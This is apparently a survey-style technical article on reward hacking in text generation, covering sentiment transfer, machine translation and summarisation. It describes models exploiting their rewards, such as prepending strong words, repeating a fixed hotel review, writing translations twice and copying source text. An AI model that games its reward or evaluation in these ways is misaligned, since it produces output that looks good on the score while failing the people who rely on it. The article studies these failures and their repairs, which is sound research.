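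The repair was to keep training the classifier alongside the generator. In addition to labeled real reviews, the classifier was now trained on the generator's outputs and learned to give them a low probability for the target sentiment. Once "game" appeared in hundreds of generated complaints, it was no longer good evidence of a real one. The uses of "game" fell from 291 to 26, and BLEU against human rewrites rose from 29.0 to 30.1. Accuracy fell by 21 points, to below the first-stage model's 68.4%, so a team that selected models by accuracy would have rejected the repaired model.

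It was also incomplete, since the final model still added "game" to positive reviews and "phone" to negative ones. "Phone" appeared 45 times in the negative outputs, compared with 6 times in the inputs. Liu and colleagues warn that several other systems with fixed classifiers, or with rules based on word frequencies, may face the same risk. B-GST used "game" 55 times and Tag&Gen used it 69 times, which supports that warning.

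### BLEU as the content reward

To compare content scores, Liu and colleagues trained another Yelp model with self-BLEU in place of SIMILE.

| Content reward | Accuracy | Perplexity | self-BLEU | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-BLEU | 91.3% | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
| SIMILE | 94.2% | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |

Training on self-BLEU raised self-BLEU by nearly 7 points but left the similarity score almost unchanged, so the extra overlap brought no measurable gain in preserved meaning. Accuracy and perplexity both got worse, and training was less stable.

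The model trained on self-BLEU more often put a strong word at the front of a sentence, where an added word breaks up the fewest word sequences. The frozen patty, the wedding dress and the Wendy's sentence beginning with "great" all come from this model. It was apparently trained with the discriminator and the fluency reward, since the comparison concerns only the content score. If so, the repair that worked with SIMILE did not fully work with BLEU. Liu and colleagues do not report how many such sentences there were, so it is hard to say how much worse BLEU was.

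### Copies and human rewrites as controls

The same scores can be computed for unchanged copies of the inputs and for rewrites by people. A sound set of scores should rank human rewrites above system outputs, and system outputs above copies. The table gives the results for both sets of reviews and for a formality dataset built from Yahoo Answers.

| Data | Accuracy, copies | Accuracy, people | Accuracy, systems | BLEU, copies | BLEU, best system |
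|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4.1% | 70.7% | 86.0–94.2% | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Amazon | 21.1% | 43.0% | 50.0–79.9% | 40.0 | 30.1 |
| Formality | 15.8% | 84.5% | 51.2–76.2% | 41.5 | 46.3 |

On both review datasets, every system has higher classifier accuracy than the human rewrites and lower BLEU than unchanged copies of the input. On Yelp, the copies also have the best (lowest) perplexity, at 204, compared with 236 for the human rewrites and at least 269 for the systems. The Yelp systems therefore beat the copies only on classifier accuracy, and accuracy above the human rewrites' 70.7% rewards something people don't do.

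The Amazon classifier assigns the intended sentiment to fewer than half of the human-written rewrites. It does better on the original test inputs, labelling 78.9% of them correctly, as the 21.1% score for unchanged copies shows. It probably does worse on the rewrites because people change the sentiment but keep the product. When someone turns a complaint about a game into praise, the word "game" stays in the sentence, and the classifier still counts it as evidence of a complaint.

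The formality scores are more sensible. People score higher than every system on accuracy, and the two best systems beat the copies on BLEU. So the trouble on the review data depends on the task and the dataset, and isn't inherent in classifiers and BLEU.

Luo and colleagues found a similar ranking on Yelp with a convolutional classifier and four human rewrites per sentence. The highest accuracy in their comparison, 96.0%, came from a method that retrieves a similar sentence from real reviews with the target sentiment instead of rewriting the original. Its BLEU was 2.9. They explain the modest accuracy of human rewrites differently. People sometimes change only a few words, they say, and the classifier can wrongly label such a sentence with the old sentiment. If so, a good small edit may leave the classifier's label unchanged while a bad one changes it.

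### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 rewrites from each system, with three raters per rewrite. Style and content were on a scale from 1 to 3. These are the results for Amazon, with the automatic accuracy alongside:

| System | Automatic accuracy | Style rating | Content rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag&Gen | 79.9% | 1.98 | 1.95 |
| B-GST | 60.3% | 2.04 | 1.77 |
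| Final model | 62.2% | 2.09 | 2.10 |

Tag&Gen leads by almost 18 points on the classifier but ranks last in human evaluation. Its use of "game" can explain only part of the classifier lead. Even if all 69 uses were in separate outputs that passed for that reason alone, they would account for only 6.9 percentage points, since there are 1,000 test sentences. Other product words may also have contributed.

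The reversal in style ratings is small, at 0.11 on a scale with a range of 2. The reported significance test covers only the average of the style, content and fluency ratings, on which the final model did significantly better. It is therefore safer to conclude that an 18-point lead in accuracy brought no visible advantage than that Tag&Gen was worse at changing sentiment. The Yelp results suggest the same, since the final model and B-GST tied at 2.42 for style even though their accuracies were 94.2% and 86.0%.

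Nobody rated the two exploiting models, so the evidence of exploitation consists of the deleted-word test, the word counts and the published examples. These establish what the models were doing, but they don't measure how much worse readers would have found their output across a whole test set.

Liu and colleagues read outputs when choosing the reward weights, so human judgement had also shaped the final model before the raters saw it, and its success can't be credited to the four rewards alone. The model also still made one-word edits, such as changing "my first stop" to "my best stop" in the wedding dress sentence, which had no obvious complaint to reverse. Its self-BLEU of 52.6 is more than twice the human figure. The repairs mostly moved its edits to places where they make grammatical sense.

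### How newer systems are trained

The content reward can use paired examples where they exist. In *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021) fine-tuned language models on formal and informal versions of the same sentences. They added a classifier reward and a BLEU reward that compared the output with the human version, so an unchanged copy of the input no longer received the maximum content reward. The BLEU reward helped little by itself, apparently because the pretrained models already preserved content well.

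Their published examples include a subtler failure. The input advises avoiding hot dogs and not watching a film with one's little sister. A GPT-2 model trained with both rewards wrote only "don't watch this movie with your little sister." This output received full confidence from the classifier and a BLEU score of 0.599. Another model's output kept the hot dog advice and received 0.925 from the classifier and a BLEU score of 0.610, so omitting half of the advice barely lowered BLEU.

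Most recent work starts with a large language model. In *RT-SFT*, Liu and Koehn (2026) describe three current approaches: prompting a model without training it, fine-tuning it on artificial pairs, and adding reinforcement learning. They use the second, creating the pairs by translating sentences in the target style into Chinese or German and back, which removes much of the style. They then train a model to restore the original sentence from the back-translated version.

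This system uses a classifier and BLEU only for evaluation, so training can't push the model towards their errors. The training targets are also always human-written sentences, not garbled ones like "great a frozen patty". Liu and Koehn tested the method on medical, Shakespearean, formal and non-toxic text. It would probably work less well for sentiment, because translating a complaint into German and back leaves it negative.

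Reinforcement learning remains in use as a second step. Gu and colleagues, who rewrite Yelp reviews to match any of five star ratings, first fine-tune on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. They then train on a weighted sum:

- **Classifier, 0.5.** The probability of the requested star rating.
- **Vocabulary, 0.3.** A score for how closely the output's words match those typical of that rating.
- **Content, 0.2.** For each word of the output, the similarity of the closest word in the input, averaged over the output.

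In principle, the same trick could work on this reward. A word such as "amazing" can raise both style scores, which carry 80% of the weight. The content score averages over only the output's words, so deleting part of a review does not lower it. The results show no sign of mass deletion, since ROUGE-L overlap with the input rose slightly during this step, from 45.2 to 47.8.

The step changed little. The sum of the style rewards rose from 0.43 to 0.45. The average distance from the requested star rating fell from 0.2234 to 0.2186, but that improvement depends on two inconsistent figures in the same row. For "very positive", the table gives a mean rating of 4.9374 and a distance from 5 of 0.0374, but that rating implies a distance of 0.0626. If the rating is correct, the average distance is 0.2237 and the improvement disappears. The metrics are all automatic, and checking whether the output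 contains typical five-star words can't distinguish a rewritten review from one that just had those words added.

Yu and colleagues report that their detoxification model outscores human rewrites on every automatic measure. Its joint score for style, similarity and fluency is 69.6, compared with 65.4 for the human rewrites, and they suggest that such models could replace human annotators when building datasets. The control rows for Yelp and Amazon are a reason for caution. Most of the difference is in similarity to the toxic input, where the model scores 82.4 and the human rewrites score 77.3, and people may have reworded more.

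In detoxification, a small edit is often the right one, since deleting a swear word can be enough. The corresponding shortcut would be to delete the swear word but leave the insult. Yu and colleagues say their model handles implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute mainly to a lack of training examples of it.

### Failures reported in newer systems

The clearest later case of reward hacking in style transfer comes from imitating a particular author. *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (2024) rewards a rewrite for being close to the target author's style and for being far from the source author's. With only these two rewards, training sometimes produced models that wrote nothing, or almost nothing. An empty text is indeed unlike the source author. The remedy was to subtract a penalty for a change in length:

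$$R=T+A-(\mathrm{LP}^{\alpha}-1),\qquad \mathrm{LP}=e^{\,1-\min(|x|,|y|)/\max(|x|,|y|)},$$

where $T$ is closeness to the target style, $A$ is distance from the source style, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the input and output. The penalty is zero when the lengths are equal and largest when the output is empty. It has no effect on a bad rewrite of the right length.

*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also imitates authors, and its evaluation is more thorough than most. The reward is the geometric mean of a style score and a meaning score, so an empty output earns almost nothing. For each target author, the method learns only about 128 numbers, which set how strongly to mix adapters (small sets of added parameters) already trained on other authors. The model can therefore change far less than in ordinary fine-tuning, which may limit what it can exploit. One variant,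 which searched for the numbers without gradients, collapsed into near-empty outputs, but these earned almost no reward, so this was a failed search and not reward hacking. The same outputs scored almost perfectly on distance from the source author's style, a measure that was not part of the reward.

The system kept its lead when Thillainathan and colleagues used style and meaning scores that were not part of training. They also had people rate 250 rewrites from five systems. The meaning score had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, while the style score used as a reward had a correlation of 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Inconsistent ratings may partly explain the low style correlation. Raters had to decide which of two authors a sentence resembled, and they agreed with one another only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Still, there is little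 evidence that raising this style score produces text that readers would attribute to the right author.

Thillainathan and colleagues list the system's typical failures as changing plain prose too little, dropping clauses from long inputs, and copying verse almost word for word. The sentiment models also copied text, but here the copying may only mean that verse is hard to rewrite.

Some style scores also still partly measure subject matter, which was the problem behind "game" and "phone". *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) acknowledges that its style reward may still reflect shared words and meaning. *Style or Content?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much content a style classifier retains. The method freezes the trained network and tests whether its internal representation of a passage in one style can be used to find the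 same passage in another style. If this works more often, the classifier has retained more content, and a generator might gain more by changing the subject.

These newer accounts don't describe a strong word placed in front of an unchanged sentence. This exploit may be less common in the newer systems because the models start from fluent rewrites instead of copies, and some systems penalise drifting from that starting point. But the Yelp exploit also had good scores, and someone discovered it only by reading the outputs and deleting their first words.

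## Machine translation

Translation is a demanding test for automatic rewards because its metrics are better than those for style transfer. The newer translation metrics are trained on human ratings of individual translations, so they come closer to measuring the intended task than sentiment classifiers, which are usually trained on star ratings.

Three families of metrics have served as rewards:

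- **COMET** compares a translation with both the source and a human reference. Variants such as COMET-Kiwi need only the source, which makes them quality estimation models.
- **BLEURT** compares a translation with a reference and never receives the source.
- **MetricX**, from Google, works with or without a reference.

*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the human ratings used to train the metric of the same name. Raters, most of them non-experts, scored translations for nearly 50 language pairs. Professionals marked individual errors, but only for four pairs.

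### Whether the reward causes the improvement

Before these metrics existed, researchers usually rewarded translation systems for their BLEU score against a reference translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the reward was responsible for the gains. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE on a BLEU reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

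A constant reward carries no information about quality. But when every reward is positive, each update raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled, which is mostly words that were already probable. The model's probabilities therefore become more concentrated, which Choshen and colleagues call peakiness. Peakiness alone can raise BLEU slightly. When they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, the model stopped improving.

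They also simulated training from realistic starting probabilities. REINFORCE made the best word the most likely within 100,000 steps only if that word had started in second place. In the real system, when the reference word was not the first choice, it ranked outside the top three about half the time.

The constant-reward result applies less directly to GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, so identical rewards produce no update. The simulations are probably still relevant, because the model has to sample an exploit or an improvement before training can reinforce it.

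There is also evidence that a learned reward can teach a model something useful. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), crowd workers compared pairs of translations and found that models trained on BLEURT left out less of the source's meaning, even where BLEU fell. This criterion, coverage, was the only one that improved consistently on all three datasets. A drop in BLEU therefore doesn't prove reward hacking.

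### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's blind spots without training a translation model on it. For each source sentence $x$, a translation model wrote a set $C$ of up to 100 different candidates. COMET scored each candidate $h$ as if the others were references, and the highest average won:

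$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}\mathrm{COMET}(x,h,h').$$

Like training, this procedure favours outputs that the metric overrates, but it can only pick from what the model has already written. In one example, a German sentence gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band. The selected translation gave 1980, although most of the candidates had the right year.

Translations selected with BLEU had genuine errors in 4.4% of numbers, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, a metric based largely on character overlap. The rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version, which learned from professional error annotations, so expert ratings did not prevent the problem.

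Amrhein and Sennrich then introduced controlled errors into correct translations. Changing one digit in a number lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.011 to 0.024 on average, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.18 to 0.27. Readers can usually understand a misspelt noun, but a wrong digit can give them a false date.

Researchers tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 artificial errors in numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples. This helped, but choosing translations with the retrained metric still produced more mismatched numbers than ordinary decoding did. They suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers too similarly for later training to separate them.

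A wrong number lowers a translation's COMET score only slightly, so a model trained on COMET gets very little reward for translating numbers correctly. Training could make the model less accurate on numbers if that slightly raised the score elsewhere.

### One sentence for every input

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a more dramatic fault in BLEURT. They trained translation systems on seven metrics, one at a time. For each source sentence, the system proposed 12 translations, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

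An English-to-German system trained with BLEURT as its reward began to translate unrelated sentences into the same clumsy hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. It produced one version of this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a second version, with one letter capitalised differently, for another 386.

BLEURT gave the same review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. During training, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. Yan and colleagues use the term "universal translations" for outputs that score highly even against unrelated references. They also found them for BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. A German-to-English system trained with BARTScore as the reward wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

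They found many similar hotel reviews in the system's training data, which explains why it could produce one so easily. They suggest that BLEURT's own training data, partly drawn from translation corpora, made it tolerant of such sentences, though they didn't test this directly. BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, where other metrics stayed stable or improved.

Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET removed the universal translations. Yan and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the outputs, which for 3,003 sentences reaches its maximum of $\log_2 3003\approx 11.55$ when every output is different. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences, while both combinations returned it to 11.55. A second metric helps here because a hotel review that gets an undeservedly high score from BLEURT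 doesn't also get one from BERTScore. Yan and colleagues warn that metrics may share faults that such comparisons can't reveal.

### Rewards without a reference

Human translations are scarce for most language pairs, so developers turn to quality estimation. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a system's output with a correct translation. The system had to translate a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky into English.

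| Output | COMET quality estimate |
|---|---|
| Correct English translation | 2.84 |
| Translation into German | 4.58 |
| Correct translation followed by five invented rules | 5.60 |

One study trained translation models by repeatedly sampling eight translations of each source, keeping the one with the highest estimated quality, and fine-tuning on it. In three of the four settings plotted, the reward rose while BLEURT, used only as a check, eventually fell. Outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length were rare at first and then surged, because each round trained the model on errors that had scored highest in the round before.

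The worst case was translation between English, Ukrainian and Czech. Average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, mainly because the model wrote in the wrong language, but COMET with references, which is closely related to the reward, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. Rejecting any candidate in the wrong language or with an unusual length relative to the source raised BLEURT to 65.9 and COMET to 79.3.

MetricX is newer and much larger, at 13 billion parameters, but has similar faults. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists its scores for four bad outputs from a task to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. When MetricX is used as a reward, its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

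| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |

The comparison doesn't include an ordinary translation, so it can't show that these outputs score higher than one. But all four scores are close to the top of a 25-point scale, and other examples score even higher. When a French sentence was supposed to be translated into German, a French paraphrase scored −0.37 and an Italian translation scored −0.35.

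Without a reference, MetricX receives only the source and the candidate, so its input doesn't specify which language the user wanted. Its scores for wrong-language output are therefore not exactly mistakes, since the Korean sentence may be a good translation even though the user requested a different language. A larger or better-trained metric would have the same problem unless its input named the target language.

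MetricX reads the source, the candidate translation and an optional reference as one joined text. Juraska and colleagues deliberately trained it to give a perfect score to a candidate that matches its reference. A small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit this design by writing its translation twice in every output, and the second copy apparently passed for a reference.

They had also prepared training examples of duplicated translations, labelled with the worst possible score, but left them out because the metric already recognised duplicates in tests. In those examples only a space separated the two copies, but the Qwen model wrote the Chinese for "Chinese translation:" between its copies, which may have been enough to avoid detection. Larger models did not learn to do this.

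### The WALAR reward

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, using only untranslated text. Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,A(x,y') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

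where $A$ measures word alignment and $y'$ is a filtered version of the translation, explained below. The language check works as a gate: a wrong-language output gets the lowest possible reward, however good its other scores.

To compute $A$, a multilingual model gives each word a contextual vector, as in BERTScore. A source word and a translated word count as aligned if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With $k$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ translated words, precision is $k/n$ and recall is $k/m$. Their harmonic mean, known as F1, simplifies to

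$$A=\frac{2k}{m+n}.$$

Suppose a source has 10 words and a 10-word translation aligns with 9 of them, so $A$ is 0.9. If the model adds 10 invented words that align with nothing, $A$ falls to $18/30=0.6$. With a weight of 20, the addition lowers the reward by 6 points, far more than the one-point spread among the four bad outputs above. Leaving words out also lowers $A$, because fewer source words are aligned.

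The alignment score rewarded copying source words into the translation, because a copied word has nearly the same meaning vector as the original. Training could therefore produce sentences that mix the two languages, and in preliminary experiments the language check did not reliably detect them. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues added a second tool that finds and masks segments that are not in the target language. In the masked translation, $y'$, copied words no longer raise the alignment score.

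They tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give scores for translation out of seven test languages. The first uses a version of BLEU that splits text into word fragments, and the second uses xCOMET, a recent member of the COMET family, with wrong-language outputs given the minimum score.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
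|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Training on MetricX alone ruined the model's ability to translate, despite a KL penalty. In some language directions, the model simply repeated the source sentence, which the metric scored as perfect. Before this training, the model already wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time, which made the exploit easy to find.

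The model trained with the language check but without the alignment score had the highest xCOMET score, but its BLEU score was lower than the untrained model's. A team that relied on xCOMET would have chosen this version. Its translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the human references, which suggests that it was padding them. Adding the alignment score reduced the average to 65.

On validation data, raising the weight on alignment from 0 to 20 lifted BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 and slightly lowered MetricX and xCOMET, but at 25 all three were worse than at 20. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted BLEU more than neural metrics that training might have inflated. But BLEU may favour the literal translations that word alignment encourages, so it isn't a neutral measure here.

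Across 1,414 language directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX's average BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. Its average score from a Gemini judge with access to references rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. BLEU rose less for two other models, by 0.5 and 1.0 points.

Native speakers compared the trained LLaMAX with the original in two language directions:

| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Original better |
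|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These ratings support the method as a whole, though they don't test the separate parts of the reward. Some of the improvement may also come simply from the model writing in the requested language more often. Before training, for example, only 83% of the outputs meant to be in Swahili were in Swahili, and afterwards nearly all were.

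Another WALAR experiment bears on the question that Choshen and colleagues raised. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the team had LLaMAX write 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. This raised BLEU to 18.82 and achieved about 70% of the full gain. The result suggests that the reward picks out better translations, although a control with randomly chosen ones would have strengthened the evidence.

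### Pairing a learned metric with a second score

Other recent systems also add a second score to the reward. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded only COMET or COMET-Kiwi, the reward rose but BLEU fell quickly. They report that the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. After they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose, which is encouraging but also expected when a model is trained on both.

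*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) gives equal weight to COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures similarity of meaning across languages. LaBSE is meant to catch fluent translations that are unfaithful to the source. The two scores had a correlation of 0.53 on 5,060 translations, so they measure partly different things. However, an unchanged copy of the source has exactly the same meaning, so this kind of similarity score can't stop a model from copying.

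Training a new reward model on examples from the task itself doesn't remove the problem either. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained one that distinguished GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from a weaker model's with 99.5% accuracy. When they used it as a reward, the weaker model learned to add content not in the source. The reward rose steadily, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations did not rise with it. The reward model had been trained to recognize only the weaker model's original mistakes, and using it as a reward produced new ones.

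### Compared with sentiment transfer

In sentiment transfer, the style classifier penalizes copying the input. A quality estimation model has no equivalent penalty because it isn't given the target language, so an unchanged copy of the source can earn full marks. WALAR adds a language check that penalizes copying. As with the sentiment classifier, the model then learned to change as little as it could, and mixed copied words into the translation.

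*PEGRL* (2026) blocks copying more directly in a related task, where a model corrects a draft translation. The reward is zero if the model returns the draft unchanged and the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95. A model could avoid this rule by changing a comma, but if the quality score is accurate, it would then receive only the reward for a weak translation.

The hotel review produced by training on BLEURT is at the opposite extreme, since it keeps nothing of the input. Self-BLEU would score it almost zero. BLEURT's comparison with the reference should also have given it a very low score, but that comparison failed.

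The invented whisky rules most resemble putting "great" in front of a complaint, because in both cases the model keeps acceptable text and adds something that raises the score. Simple programs can detect many of the other exploits by identifying the language, comparing numbers or counting repeated outputs. Length limits catch a long list of invented rules, but a short invention can pass them, and He and colleagues acknowledge that such errors remained hard to identify after their repair.

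## Summarisation and simplification

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a summariser can't score well by returning its input unchanged. Simplification is closer to style transfer, because it should keep the content while making the text easier to read. Researchers have trained or judged models for these tasks on three kinds of score: overlap with a human reference, support from the source, and ease of reading.

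### ROUGE as the reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network, the standard design of the time, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It first learned to imitate human-written summaries. From there they trained one copy on ROUGE-L alone and another on a mixed objective,

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{rl}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{ml}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984,$$

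where $L_{\text{rl}}$ is the loss from reward training and $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss. (The two losses differ greatly in size, so $\gamma$ overstates the role of the reward.) Five crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
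| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores in the table had the worst ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments, including "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 44.0 for the mixed model's summary and 41.6 for the imitation model's. The model learned to produce such fragments in training, and they were its most common readability fault.

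Adding sentence fragments to a summary can raise its expected score. If $k$ words match between a summary of $m$ words and a reference of $n$ words, the balanced score is $F=2k/(m+n)$. Adding a word that matches with probability $p$ changes the expected score to $2(k+p)/(m+n+1)$, which is an improvement whenever $p>F/2$. At a score of 0.39, any word with more than about a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

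The imitation loss penalised fragments, because people rarely write them, but it did not make the summaries accurate. The mixed model's summary of the same article reads well enough but describes Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races are a tally between two other drivers.

### Selecting harder for the same score

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward model they had trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For each post, they sampled $N$ summaries from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people whether they preferred it to the human-written reference. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for the score, and they raised it as high as 2,048.

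When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they were selected by the learned reward, and it then fell faster. ROUGE agreed with human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

This experiment selected outputs without training a model on the score. Training can move a model much further from its starting point. One measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which for this kind of selection is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 6.6 at $N=2048$. Stiennon and colleagues trained one model too hard on an early version of their learned reward, and its KL divergence reached 250. It wrote in a strange dialect, as in "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and often ended with "pls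 halp". With that much training, the reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

They also tested the learned reward by hand. They added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller of two reward models scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, while the larger one scored the original higher 74.5% of the time. Many other posters in the data do ask for advice, so the question was probably a spurious sign of a good summary.

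The learned reward worked well with a suitable KL penalty. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times larger.

Both studies are now dated, and other rewards have largely replaced ROUGE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) used BERTScore instead, citing repetition and poor fluency under a pure ROUGE reward. Learned preference models followed, and Gehrmann credits the OpenAI work with popularising PPO for text generation.

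ROUGE is still used as one component of a reward. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trains Qwen models to summarise dialogues with GRPO. When ROUGE was added to a BERTScore reward, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use more of the references' wording. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 48.4 to 58.8, while its BERTScore, which is meant to capture meaning, barely changed, from 83.42 to 83.50.

### Asking whether the source supports the summary

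Human references aren't always accurate either. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news articles for which raters strongly preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. Ten of the references contained information that was not in the article. A model trained with a ROUGE reward would score higher for inventing the same details.

Factual-consistency scores compare the summary with its source. Some use an entailment classifier, which estimates whether the source implies a summary sentence. Others generate questions and check whether the answers found in the summary match those found in the source. More recent ones use networks trained to score how well a document supports a claim, or general language models prompted to do so.

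Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried to raise such scores without improving the summary. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest, and arrived at the phrase "the document discusses". A second phrase asserted that the summary was consistent with the document. The table gives one example per metric, each with a different summary. The researchers chose these examples because the effect is large.

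| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval (trained scorer) | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore (trained scorer) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck (trained scorer) | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Appending a phrase raised these four metrics by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, and the phrase by itself scored over 0.2 higher than a real summary. Correcting a summary's factual errors raised scores about as much as appending the phrase did, except on SummaC-Conv, where corrections brought no gain. Corrections also did not raise scores on QuestEval, which uses questions and answers.

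For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last column is the average of the other two, $(0.48+0.99)/2\approx0.74$ and $(0.005+0.98)/2\approx0.49$, so in these examples the harmless sentence offsets the bad one's low score. If a metric averages over sentences, adding $j$ harmless sentences with score $f$ changes a summary's score from $s$ to $(s+jf)/(j+1)$, which approaches $f$ as $j$ grows. Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would remove this loophole. The SummaC-Conv and AlignScore examples score well above the average, so the phrase probably also changes how those metrics score the rest of the summary.

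GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency directly, hardly reacted to the appended phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2% with ordinary sources. Gehrmann found that a specialised metric was more accurate than prompted models, including GPT-5, on 7,793 summaries with human labels.

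Ramprasad and Wallace built these exploits by hand and did not train a summariser on the scores. A summariser might never produce a phrase like "the summary entails the information the document discusses" during reward training, but summarisers routinely include irrelevant sentences from the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace added such a sentence to an inaccurate summary, most of the metrics rose, often by as much as when they corrected the errors.

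### Copying sentences and saying less

A summary sentence copied from the source is almost automatically supported by it. *FEQA* (2020) observes that summarisers that only extract sentences are largely faithful for this reason, and that errors become more frequent as models write more abstractly. An improvement in faithfulness may therefore come entirely from extra copying. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by comparing systems with a control that copied just as much, and found that then-recent methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat the control.

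The clearest measurement in a trained model comes from a neighbouring task, answering questions from retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used the share of supported sentences as the reward. If $\rho$ is the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model writes itself, then

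$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences receives an average reward of 0.878, and a fully copied one receives 0.981. The model can therefore increase its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences any more accurate.

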